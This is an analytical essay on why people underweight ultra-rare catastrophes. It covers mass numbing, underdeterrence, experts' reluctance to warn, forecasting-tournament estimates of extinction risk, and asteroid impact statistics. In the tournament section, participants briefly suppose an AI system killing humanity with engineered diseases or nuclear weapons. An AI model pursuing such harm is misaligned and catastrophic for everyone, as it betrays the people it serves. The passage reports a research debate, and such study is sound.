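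In an experiment, Sunstein asked law students how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from drinking water. Making the risk ten times larger raised the amounts by much less than a factor of ten. If people react this way to extinction, they will probably be more alarmed by it than its probability warrants, and a vivid account of it might lead the public to demand too much precaution.

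Sunstein's argument and Wiener's are compatible if people who have a frightening picture of an unlikely event worry about it almost regardless of the odds, while everyone else ignores it. The public would then be divided, with few people moderately concerned.

In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey gave people money, exposed it to a chance of loss and had them bid for insurance. When the chance of loss was high, most bids were close to the expected loss. When it was only 1%, many people bid nothing, others bid several times the expected loss, and hardly anyone bid close to it. The stakes were small, and a 1% chance is very high by the standards of asteroid research, so the proportions may not carry over to real catastrophes. But the experiment shows why an average can mislead, since the average level of worry would look moderate if half the public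 ignored a danger and the other half was terrified of it.

According to Wiener's review, Posner's book assumed that most people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. Posner therefore valued each life lost in such an event at only $50,000, when the US government was using about $7 million for health regulations. He counted the 6 billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, another 6 billion in future generations, which put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. He deliberately used a low value per life to show that precautions would be worth paying for even then. Wiener notes that Posner recognised that economic theory does not support such a low value, since the value of avoiding a death should hardly change as an already small probability falls further. Wiener added that research by Slovic, Weber and others complicates Posner's assumption, because people sometimes overstate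 rare risks that they dread.

### The number of lives

*Mass numbing* concerns the size of a disaster rather than its probability. In a well-known study published in 1997, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People thought a programme was more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000.

Economists have found a similar effect, which they call *scope insensitivity*, when they ask what people would pay to protect nature. In a 1993 survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much their households would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

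Mass numbing can weaken concern about ultra-rare extreme risks even among people who understand the odds. If concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, the certain loss of 8,000 lives produces about 89 units of concern. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 8 billion lives has the same expected deaths but produces only about 0.09 units, a thousand times less. The square root is only an illustration. When expected deaths are equal, any rule by which concern grows more slowly than deaths gives a small chance of a huge disaster less weight than a smaller disaster that is certain to happen.

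However, the bird survey is an extreme case. When the economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in the 1990s, he found that in most of them people would pay more for larger benefits, though often not in proportion. People can also have good reasons for an answer that seems to ignore the number of birds. For example, a household may have decided to give about $80 to wildlife each year, regardless of how many birds need help.

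Extinction would also prevent all future lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether ordinary people agree, in studies published in 2019 with about 2,500 British and American participants. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone.

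Most people thought extinction would be bad and that humanity should prevent it. But in one British sample, fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that the difference between 80% of people dying and everyone dying is greater than the difference between nobody dying and 80% dying. The rest apparently thought mainly of the people who would die, and the first 80% is four times as many people as the remaining 20%.

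More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers changed the victims to an animal species, described humanity dying out with less direct harm to anyone alive, or reminded people of the long-term consequences. Most also took Parfit's view when told that survival would lead to a very good future. The original question therefore seems to have drawn people's attention to the immediate deaths, rather than revealing a settled belief that future people do not matter.

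These studies cannot explain indifference to catastrophe as a whole, because even a person who ignores future generations should be horrified by the death of 8 billion people. But that person may have no reason to consider extinction far worse than a disaster that humanity survives. Ignoring future generations is not clearly a mistake, since philosophers disagree about how much weight to give people who might never exist.

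Some indirect evidence suggests that experts are less prone to mass numbing. When experts and lay groups ranked 30 activities in 1979, the experts' rankings matched yearly deaths much more closely. But experts can calculate a death toll without feeling its weight, so this result doesn't show that they would feel more concern about 8 billion deaths that have never happened.

### Penalties that nobody would be left to impose

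Wiener's other cause is *underdeterrence*. Laws discourage dangerous behaviour by making people pay for the harm they cause, but this works badly when the harm exceeds what they could pay. For example, a company with assets of $10 billion might do work that carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its assets, so its expected liability is $10 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $10 million on safety, when up to $10 billion would be justified. If the disaster killed everyone, no court would be left to collect even the company's assets.

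Politicians face a similar problem, because voters can punish a government for mishandling a flood, but no voters would be left after human extinction. Successful prevention is also hard to reward. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who observes that the cost of preventing a rare disaster is easy to calculate, but it is hard to tell whether the measure worked or no disaster was coming anyway.

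In his 2005 review, Wiener contrasts sudden catastrophes, which may give no warning, with the overuse of forests and fisheries. As a resource runs short, its price rises or people notice the damage, and societies often respond. He cites the treaty to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals as an example of successful cooperation.

Underdeterrence is a convincing reason why companies and governments might do too little about a danger, but it poorly explains what people think of it. Voters can worry about a danger even when penalties are weak, and their government could still have no incentive to act. Legal punishment is also not the only deterrent. The directors of a reckless company would die with everyone else, which gives them a strong personal reason for caution. That reason affects them only if they take the danger seriously, and whether they do is a question of psychology.

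### The cost of giving a warning

The public may also be calm because experts have not said how worried they are. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they fear blame if nothing happens.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. A vaccine would prevent all the harm but cost $10 billion, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. People told that their warning about the virus would be anonymous rated their willingness to give it at 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.56 for those who would have to give their names.

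Another study isolated the effect of low probability. Participants imagined warning of a storm. For some it was unlikely but enormous, with a 1% chance of 100 million deaths, and for others it was smaller but almost certain, with a 99% chance of one million deaths. Expected deaths were almost the same, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases. Local policymakers in the United States also had a stronger preference for anonymity when warning of an unlikely, large loss of revenue than of a likely, small one. In addition, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely but severe AI risk than about a likely, moderate one.

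Experts have good reason to fear looking wrong when they warn of an unlikely disaster. An expert who correctly says that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening this year will look wrong 99 times out of 100. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, mistakenly consider a warning less justified if the disaster then fails to occur, even though the warner could not have known that it would not.

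The differences were modest, often around half a point on a rating scale, and participants only imagined giving a warning, with no risk to their own careers. If the results carry over to real experts, those experts would be more worried in private than they appear in public, which would complicate Wiener's claim. The gap between experts and the public would then be wider than public statements suggest, partly because of the experts' own silence. Their reluctance to warn should also weaken over time, because participants were more willing to warn when others had already done so.

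Stating the probability openly seems to help. Participants blamed mistaken warners less, and trusted them more, if they had said from the start that the disaster was unlikely. Research on real hazards supports similar advice. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports a study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that people are more likely to trust and follow warnings of snow and ice when forecasters give a probability. Snowstorms are common enough for people to check over a few winters whether the forecasters are right, which is impossible with a forecast of extinction.

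### Good reasons to ignore an expert

All the psychological explanations assume that people would worry more if they judged the evidence properly. In *Communication Failure*, the economists Colo and Pommey (2026) offer a rival explanation in which everyone is rational and people still ignore the warnings. Their main example is climate change. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) made a similar argument about forecasts of rare events in general.

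The model has *n* people and one expert. Each person chooses how much to engage in an activity, such as burning fuel, that benefits them but adds to a shared harm. Only the expert knows how severe the harm will be. She sends everyone a message about its severity, which they cannot check, before they choose.

The expert and her audience want different things. Each person stops burning fuel when the benefit of burning a little more equals the extra damage to that person. The expert cares about everyone's welfare, so she wants them to stop when the benefit equals the extra damage to all *n* people. In the model, she would therefore like each person to act as if the harm were *n* times as severe as it is. People realise that this gives her a motive to exaggerate, however mild the harm, so they learn nothing from her warning and act on what they already believed. Colo and Pommey say that experts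 "speak into the wind". The two economists think that real experts generally tell the truth, but honesty doesn't help if the audience cannot tell an honest warning from an exaggerated one.

Colo and Pommey prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, communication fails completely whenever

*average severity people expect ≤ n × lowest severity they think possible*.

If people think the severity is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 50, the average is 25.5, so no message can inform a group of 26 or more. If the range is only 1 to 2, the average is 1.5, so even a group of two is too large. Communication is therefore hardest when there are many people and little uncertainty about the harm.

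This second condition fits ultra-rare extreme risks badly, because the severity of an unprecedented danger is extremely uncertain and the lowest possibility is often close to no harm at all. The condition for complete failure may therefore not hold, even with billions of people. Still, the expert could convey very little, because the model implies that she can credibly say only whether the harm is above or below some level, which must be less than the worst case divided by *n*. With a million people, she might convince them that the harm is more than a trivial fraction of the worst case, but she could not credibly tell them whether it is a tenth or nine-tenths of it.

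Several of the model's assumptions are open to doubt. Colo and Pommey accept that scientists have reputations to protect, which makes real warnings more credible, and that independent experts who disagree might reveal more than a single panel. They think the model best describes climate science in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the public had heard that scientists were worried but could not yet see the warming.

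Another problem is that the model assumes experts lose nothing by giving a warning, whereas Caviola and colleagues found that experts expect it to damage their reputations. If the public knew this, it should take a warning more seriously, since someone who was only exaggerating would have less reason to risk that damage. But the public could suspect experts of exaggerating while they are actually holding back.

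The model also doesn't explain why people start out calm. It shows only that warnings fail to change their minds. By the same logic, a population that already feared the worst would ignore the expert's reassurances and stay afraid. To explain low concern, Colo and Pommey must assume that people start with a low estimate of the harm, and unavailability is one possible reason they might.

Even so, Colo and Pommey's account leads to different predictions from the psychological ones, and they suggest several ways to test it. If they are right, people should find the same expert message less credible when more people contribute to the problem, so they should trust advice about local pollution more than advice about the global climate. Inattention would not produce that difference. Distrust should also appear across the political spectrum, rather than mainly among people whose politics conflict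 with the message. And people should care more about whether an expert shares their interests than about whether the expert is competent. Colo and Pommey cite experiments by Arthur Lupia and field research by Matto Mildenberger and colleagues that support this last prediction. But people might prefer speakers who share their interests for many reasons, so comparing problems with different numbers of contributors is the better test.

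Large asteroids offer another test. Nobody's behaviour makes a collision more likely, so astronomers have no reason to exaggerate to change how people live, though they may want money for telescopes. Nobody remembers a large impact either. If people believe astronomers more readily than climate scientists, that would support Colo and Pommey's explanation. If they take equally little notice of both, the lack of remembered examples is the more likely cause.

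A survey could also ask people what probability experts give a danger and what probability they give it themselves. People who distrust experts in the way Colo and Pommey describe can be expected to know the experts' figure but reject it. People affected by mass numbing, or by never having seen the danger occur, could accept the figure and still not worry. The test works only if people can give meaningful numbers for very small probabilities.

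## How people put a number on a very small probability

How much a very small probability means depends on how someone arrived at it. They may have used a *counted frequency*, which is how often similar events have happened before, or a *physical model*, which is a calculation from the event's known causes. If neither is available, they have to rely on *bare judgement*, weighing arguments and analogies and choosing a figure that seems right.

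Large asteroids have the best counts of past events, because the Moon preserves a long record of impacts. In 2022 the scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used that record to estimate that the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid hitting the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 300 million. Estimates for abrupt climate change depend more on physical models. Scientists can check these models against past temperatures, but they have few ways to check them for the conditions an abrupt shift could create. No model of the atmosphere can calculate how farmers and governments would respond.

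People estimating the risk from AI have almost nothing to count or calculate. Statisticians estimate the chance of a one-off event by looking for a *reference class*, a group of similar past events. The psychologist David Mandel (2023) points out in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* that no past events closely resemble a loss of control over superhuman AI, so people on both sides argue from loose analogies. Someone who thinks of species that met a more capable competitor will give a high number, and someone who thinks of earlier inventions that people feared needlessly will give a low one.

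RAND's assessment covers all three hazards, so planners who use it to set priorities have to compare an asteroid risk that astronomers can calculate with an AI risk that nobody can calculate.

Even for asteroids, the count supplies only part of the answer, because a catastrophe requires more than an impact:

*chance of catastrophe = chance of the event × chance that the event becomes a catastrophe*

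A long record may settle the first factor but provide little evidence about the second. In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that every route to extinction requires events that have either been very improbable historically or never happened. Any estimate of the probability of extinction therefore relies partly on judgement.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

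The largest attempt to collect such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or long-run dangers in general.

The participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued again and revised their forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task, so their forecasts were far more considered than most survey answers.

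The organisers gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. They also wanted to reward accuracy, but they could not wait until 2100 to pay people. For questions about the years after 2030, they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which each person also predicts the other participants' answers and scores higher for predicting them well. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for predicting other forecasters' answers rather than the events themselves.

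A catastrophe, in the tournament's definition, kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together. Those for separate causes come from the institute's summaries by topic, including Rose Hadshar's on AI and one by Bridget Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The medians for the period up to 2100 were:

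| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Except in the top row, "experts" means specialists in that danger. There were only about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and seven for pathogens. The organisers kept the two questions about pathogens out of the team discussions because they feared participants would come up with dangerous ideas. The tournament had no corresponding question about climate change. Superforecasters put the risk from natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.05% for catastrophe and 0.0043% for extinction.

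Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about the probability of a catastrophe when they had fewer past events to count. They almost agreed about natural pathogens, which have killed large numbers of people many times. The experts' figure was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons, nearly four times for engineered pathogens and almost six times for AI. The pattern is less clear for extinction, where the widest gap, a factor of 100, was over engineered pathogens rather than AI.

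Dividing the median estimate for nuclear extinction by the median for nuclear catastrophe gives a rough chance that such a catastrophe would end humanity, about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about *nuclear winter*, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Estimates of nuclear winter rely on physical models that nobody has been able to test. Some participants doubted that volcanic eruptions were a good guide to burning cities. Some suspected that the researchers' support for arms control had influenced the models, though they could not tell whether the support or the models had come first.

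### Why a count does not settle the matter

The participants' written arguments show that even counting past events can lead to very different probabilities. Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity, so many forecasters counted zero nuclear catastrophes in 77 years. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and found one or two, which implies a yearly chance of between 1.3% and 2.6%. Some excluded the Second World War as too exceptional to be a guide, which brought the count back to zero. One team noted that such choices could change the final probability tenfold or more.

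Some of those who started from zero used the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts its yearly chance below 3 divided by *n*, with 95% confidence. For 77 years, the limit is 3.9% a year. A yearly chance that high would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely, so the rule excludes almost nothing that anyone in the tournament believed.

Epidemics have a much longer record and were the best-documented danger in the tournament. Most teams estimated that, historically, the yearly chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years was about 0.3%, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Yet the median forecast was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biological-risk experts. Both groups lowered the historical rate to account for vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene, which is sensible, but the size of the reduction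 was their own judgement. That judgement changed the forecast more than the choice between superforecasters and experts did.

With AI, participants had only arguments to weigh, and the ones Hadshar reports include no numbers. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Their opponents replied that such a system might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has yet thought of, and might need to succeed only once.

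The disagreement mattered less when participants decided how to allocate resources. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, perhaps because they thought AI safety was underfunded.

### The public's answer, asked in two ways

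Alongside the tournament, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. They were better educated than the general public but were not experts or practised forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6% and well above the superforecasters' 1%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Their median for extinction caused by nuclear weapons was also 2%, almost four times the nuclear experts' figure and 27 times the superforecasters'.

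Mandel takes the AI results as a sign that experts and the public agree about AI, though not about nuclear power, but he says the basis for the agreement is unclear. If the graduates' numbers can be taken at face value, the results also don't show Wiener's reversal, since the public was about as pessimistic as the experts about AI and more pessimistic about nuclear war.

But the graduates' numbers fit together badly. They gave a 7% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over 10% of humanity by the same year. Together, these medians imply that more than half of nuclear attacks that kill over 1,000 people would kill more than about 800 million. The superforecasters' medians imply about one in eight. The graduates also gave nuclear extinction a 1% chance by 2030 and the same chance by 2050. Many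 of them probably used 1% to mean "hardly any chance" because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero.

Their views of the more distant future have the same problem. Williams's summary of the tournament's broader questions gives the graduates' median year for human extinction as 2500, compared with 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. But the graduates also expected only 9 billion more people to be born, which would take roughly 70 years at the current rate of about 130 million births a year.

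The institute then tested how much the *elicitation* (the procedure and wording used to obtain a probability) had affected the answers. In a follow-up survey, researchers showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then asked people to complete the statement that there is a "1-in-X" chance of human extinction by 2100 by filling in X.

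The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The second figure appears in some later accounts. The all-cause estimate had fallen by a factor of 750,000 and the AI estimate by a factor of 600,000.

The experiment changed both the answer format and the accompanying examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Asking for a percentage may lead people to choose whole numbers between 1 and 99, which would make the first answer too high. A list that mentions lightning and future presidents may lead them to think a very small number is expected, which would make the second too low. Most of the graduates probably had no settled probability in mind and based their answers on the format and examples they were given.

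Earlier surveys had produced unstable results. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two identically worded surveys by a researcher named Greenberg, each of more than 200 people recruited online. The median answer was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. Greenberg offered 18 answers, six of them below 1%. In a study by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so a person who thought extinction practically impossible had to choose 1%. A US survey by Rethink Priorities found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

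A claim that the public overestimates or underestimates the risk of extinction therefore means little unless we know how people were asked for their estimates, because the same people can appear panicked or complacent depending on the answer format. The graduates' estimate was five times the superforecasters' when given as a percentage, but when given as odds it was 150,000 times lower than the superforecasters' percentage and 900,000 times lower than the experts'.

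Comparisons between dangers may depend less on the answer format than absolute estimates do. The graduates' estimate for AI was two-fifths of their estimate for all causes when they gave percentages, and half of it when they gave odds. They seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other threats, but almost none of the absolute level of risk. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that rankings are safer evidence of what the public thinks than probabilities are.

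Nobody repeated the wording experiment with the tournament's experts or superforecasters. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally in the comments on its announcement, expected a smaller effect on them because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could turn an expert median of 2% into 1 in 50,000. That objection is fair. When experts and the public are compared and one group answers in percentages and the other in odds, the format alone may explain the difference between them.

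### Disagreement within each group

A median also doesn't show how much a group's estimates differ. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that, on each of four questions about extinction, between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly zero. They were probably rounding down, since an answer of zero strictly means that no evidence could ever change their minds.

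Most of the AI experts' answers to the same question lay between about one in a thousand and near certainty. That range is narrower than the superforecasters' as a ratio, but much wider in percentage points. Mandel notes that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates spanned a wider range than any other group's. With so much disagreement, the choice between mean and median matters a great deal. In a group of 29, one person who answers 90% adds about three percentage points to the mean, as much as the AI experts' median.

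The experts were also not a random sample of their professions. The institute recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours on such work in the previous year, compared with 11% of superforecasters. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has done much to promote concern about extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The sample may have narrowed further because 51% of experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to study it and to spend months discussing it. The tournament therefore cannot show that AI researchers or virologists in general are more worried than other people.

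Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on short-run questions, where the safest guess is usually that nothing dramatic will happen. The habit of guessing this way may help or hurt their accuracy on a question about the end of the century.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither group had materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for their existing beliefs when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by events. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

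Some participants gave more ordinary explanations, recalling that comments from teammates could take more than a week to arrive and that they had lost motivation by then. But a smaller, later project by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that fatigue was not the whole cause. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the points their disagreement depended on. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

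### What the first results show about accuracy

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than the educated public. However, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

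Everyone underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

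The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI but further off on clean technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50.

The experts saw AI's progress more clearly, but the data do not show that they also judge the risk of extinction from AI better. Across all participants, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-run risks. Participants who did better at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates, and the five AI experts who scored best on it put extinction from AI at 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. But the superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

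The underlying difficulty, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) identified in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* before the tournament began, is that feedback on existential risk comes slowly and short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 0.02% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.0001%. Human survival to 2030 would provide very little evidence about which group was right. An observer who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by only 50.005% to 49.995%.

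Events can at least test some of the beliefs behind the numbers. Rapid progress should make an early arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (here, cheap systems that can fully replace human labour) seem more likely. In a survey after the tournament, participants said how they would judge the danger if such systems existed by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So even if AI develops as fast as the experts expect, and the superforecasters accept this, the experts' estimate would still be six times as high.

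## Asteroid impacts: what experts know and what the public wants

Large asteroids fit Wiener's argument only in part. No living person has experienced a large impact, and Friedman's respondents ranked asteroid collisions 95th out of 100 risks for worry. But the second premise also requires experts to be worried, and since the late 1990s astronomers have found most of the largest asteroids and ruled out a collision with those in the near future.

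### How astronomers estimate the risk

Estimates begin with the *size-frequency curve*, which shows how many asteroids there are above each size. A direct count would be too low because telescopes miss many that are small, dark or far away. To correct for this, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, simulated a population of asteroids and calculated what share of them a telescope survey in Arizona would have detected. They adjusted the population until the simulated detections matched the survey's more than 15,000 real ones. These telescopes measure only brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so the researchers used infrared observations of 428 asteroids to convert brightness into size.

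They estimate that about 830 asteroids wider than a kilometre, give or take 60, have orbits that bring them near the Earth's. Each has roughly a 0.2% chance of hitting the Earth in a million years, so together they should cause about 1.6 impacts in that time. The results for several sizes were:

| Width of asteroid | Average time between impacts | Chance of an impact in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 metres | 40 years | 92% |
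| Over 140 metres | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 |
| Over 1 kilometre | 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 |
| Over 5 kilometres | 33 million years | 1 in 330,000 |

The top row is the least certain. Observations of fireballs suggest that 10-metre asteroids arrive about every ten years, four times as often as the model predicts. Estimates for larger asteroids agree better. *Debiased albedo distribution for Near Earth Objects* (Morbidelli, Delbo and colleagues, 2020) puts the average time between impacts by kilometre-sized asteroids at 750,000 years.

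Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, reached a similar result for asteroids over 140 metres by a more direct method. Six undergraduates followed five million simulated asteroids for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaling this to the real population gives about one impact every 11,000 years, though one hit more or fewer would have changed the frequency by a third. Nugent and colleagues also found that estimates had stayed roughly constant since 1941.

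### What the search has changed

The risk to people now alive has fallen a great deal, although the estimated frequency of impacts has hardly changed. Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit, they can usually tell whether it will hit the Earth in the next century. By 2011 they had met their goal of finding 90% of kilometre-sized asteroids, according to *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and an estimated 50 still to be found, so the search is about 95% complete.

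That percentage is less exact than it looks. NASA's 874 discoveries outnumber the 830 asteroids that Nesvorný and colleagues estimate exist, although the figures agree within the margin of error. The percentage is inexact partly because astronomers usually infer size from brightness, and they keep revising the brightness figures. Revisions between October 2022 and March 2023 removed 49 asteroids from the brightest group.

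These figures are good enough for a rough calculation of expected loss. Suppose that a kilometre-sized impact would kill a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. If astronomers had not found any of these asteroids, the expected loss would be

*800 million deaths ÷ 640,000 years = 1,250 deaths a year*.

No known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, as Nugent and colleagues note, so only the undiscovered ones still count. If 50 out of 924 remain, the expected loss is

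*1,250 × 50 ÷ 924 = about 68 deaths a year*.

The chance of such an impact in the next century falls from 1 in 6,400 to about 1 in 120,000.

The death toll is the least certain part of this calculation. Dust from a very large impact could darken the sky enough to stop plants growing, but researchers can check their models only against old craters, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. If a kilometre-sized impact killed everyone, both expected losses would be ten times higher, but the search would still have removed about 95% of the risk.

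The calculation also assumes that undiscovered asteroids have much the same orbits as known ones. Nugent and colleagues think this is likely because the estimated impact frequency has stayed roughly the same through decades of discoveries. They are less confident about comets that rarely visit the inner solar system. These comets can strike three times as fast as an asteroid, with nine times the energy for the same mass, and astronomers know much less about how many there are.

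### What astronomers still warn about

In a lecture published by the New Statesman, the astronomer Martin Rees said that asteroids do not keep him awake at night, because their risk is one of the few that scientists can quantify and it isn't growing. He thought the yearly risk of nuclear destruction during the Cold War was about 10,000 times greater. Rees otherwise agrees with Wiener. He said that people in rich countries worry too much about plane crashes and traces of carcinogens in food, and too little about disasters that have not happened yet, though he mainly meant disasters that humans create.

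Other specialists still warn about asteroids. In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, says a dangerous asteroid is certain to hit eventually if nobody acts. Katie Kumamoto, who leads planetary defence work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, names undiscovered asteroids as one of the biggest risks.

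Most of the undiscovered asteroids are smaller than a kilometre. A US law told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, estimated the agency had located only about 40% of these asteroids, which number some 25,000. Grav, Mainzer and Masiero (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expect a new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to raise the share to about 76% over five years. NASA was still building the telescope in October (NASA, 2026).

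An asteroid a few hundred metres wide could devastate a region but would not kill a large share of humanity, so warnings about such asteroids do not show that experts are worried about an ultra-rare extreme risk. A survey could find that astronomers are more concerned than their public statements suggest, but those statements are consistent with the calculation. Astronomers have found most of the largest asteroids, and the remaining work is mainly on smaller ones.

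Astronomers also have some evidence that they could prevent an impact. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres a second, which could be enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth if the push came years or decades in advance. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) describes the first close images of the result, which show that a stadium-sized crater has flattened one side of Dimorphos. However, a kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density would be about 290 times as massive as Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed far less.

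### The asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, the public briefly had a real impact warning, about an asteroid called 2024 YR4. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1% on 27 January. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning two days later. The probability rose above 3% in February and then fell almost to zero within days.

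This rise and fall is normal. Astronomers first know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere within a long band of possible positions. Suppose the band is a million kilometres long, the Earth lies inside it, and every position is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the band to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. The next measurement will probably leave the Earth outside the band, and the chance will drop to zero. If the estimates are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss.

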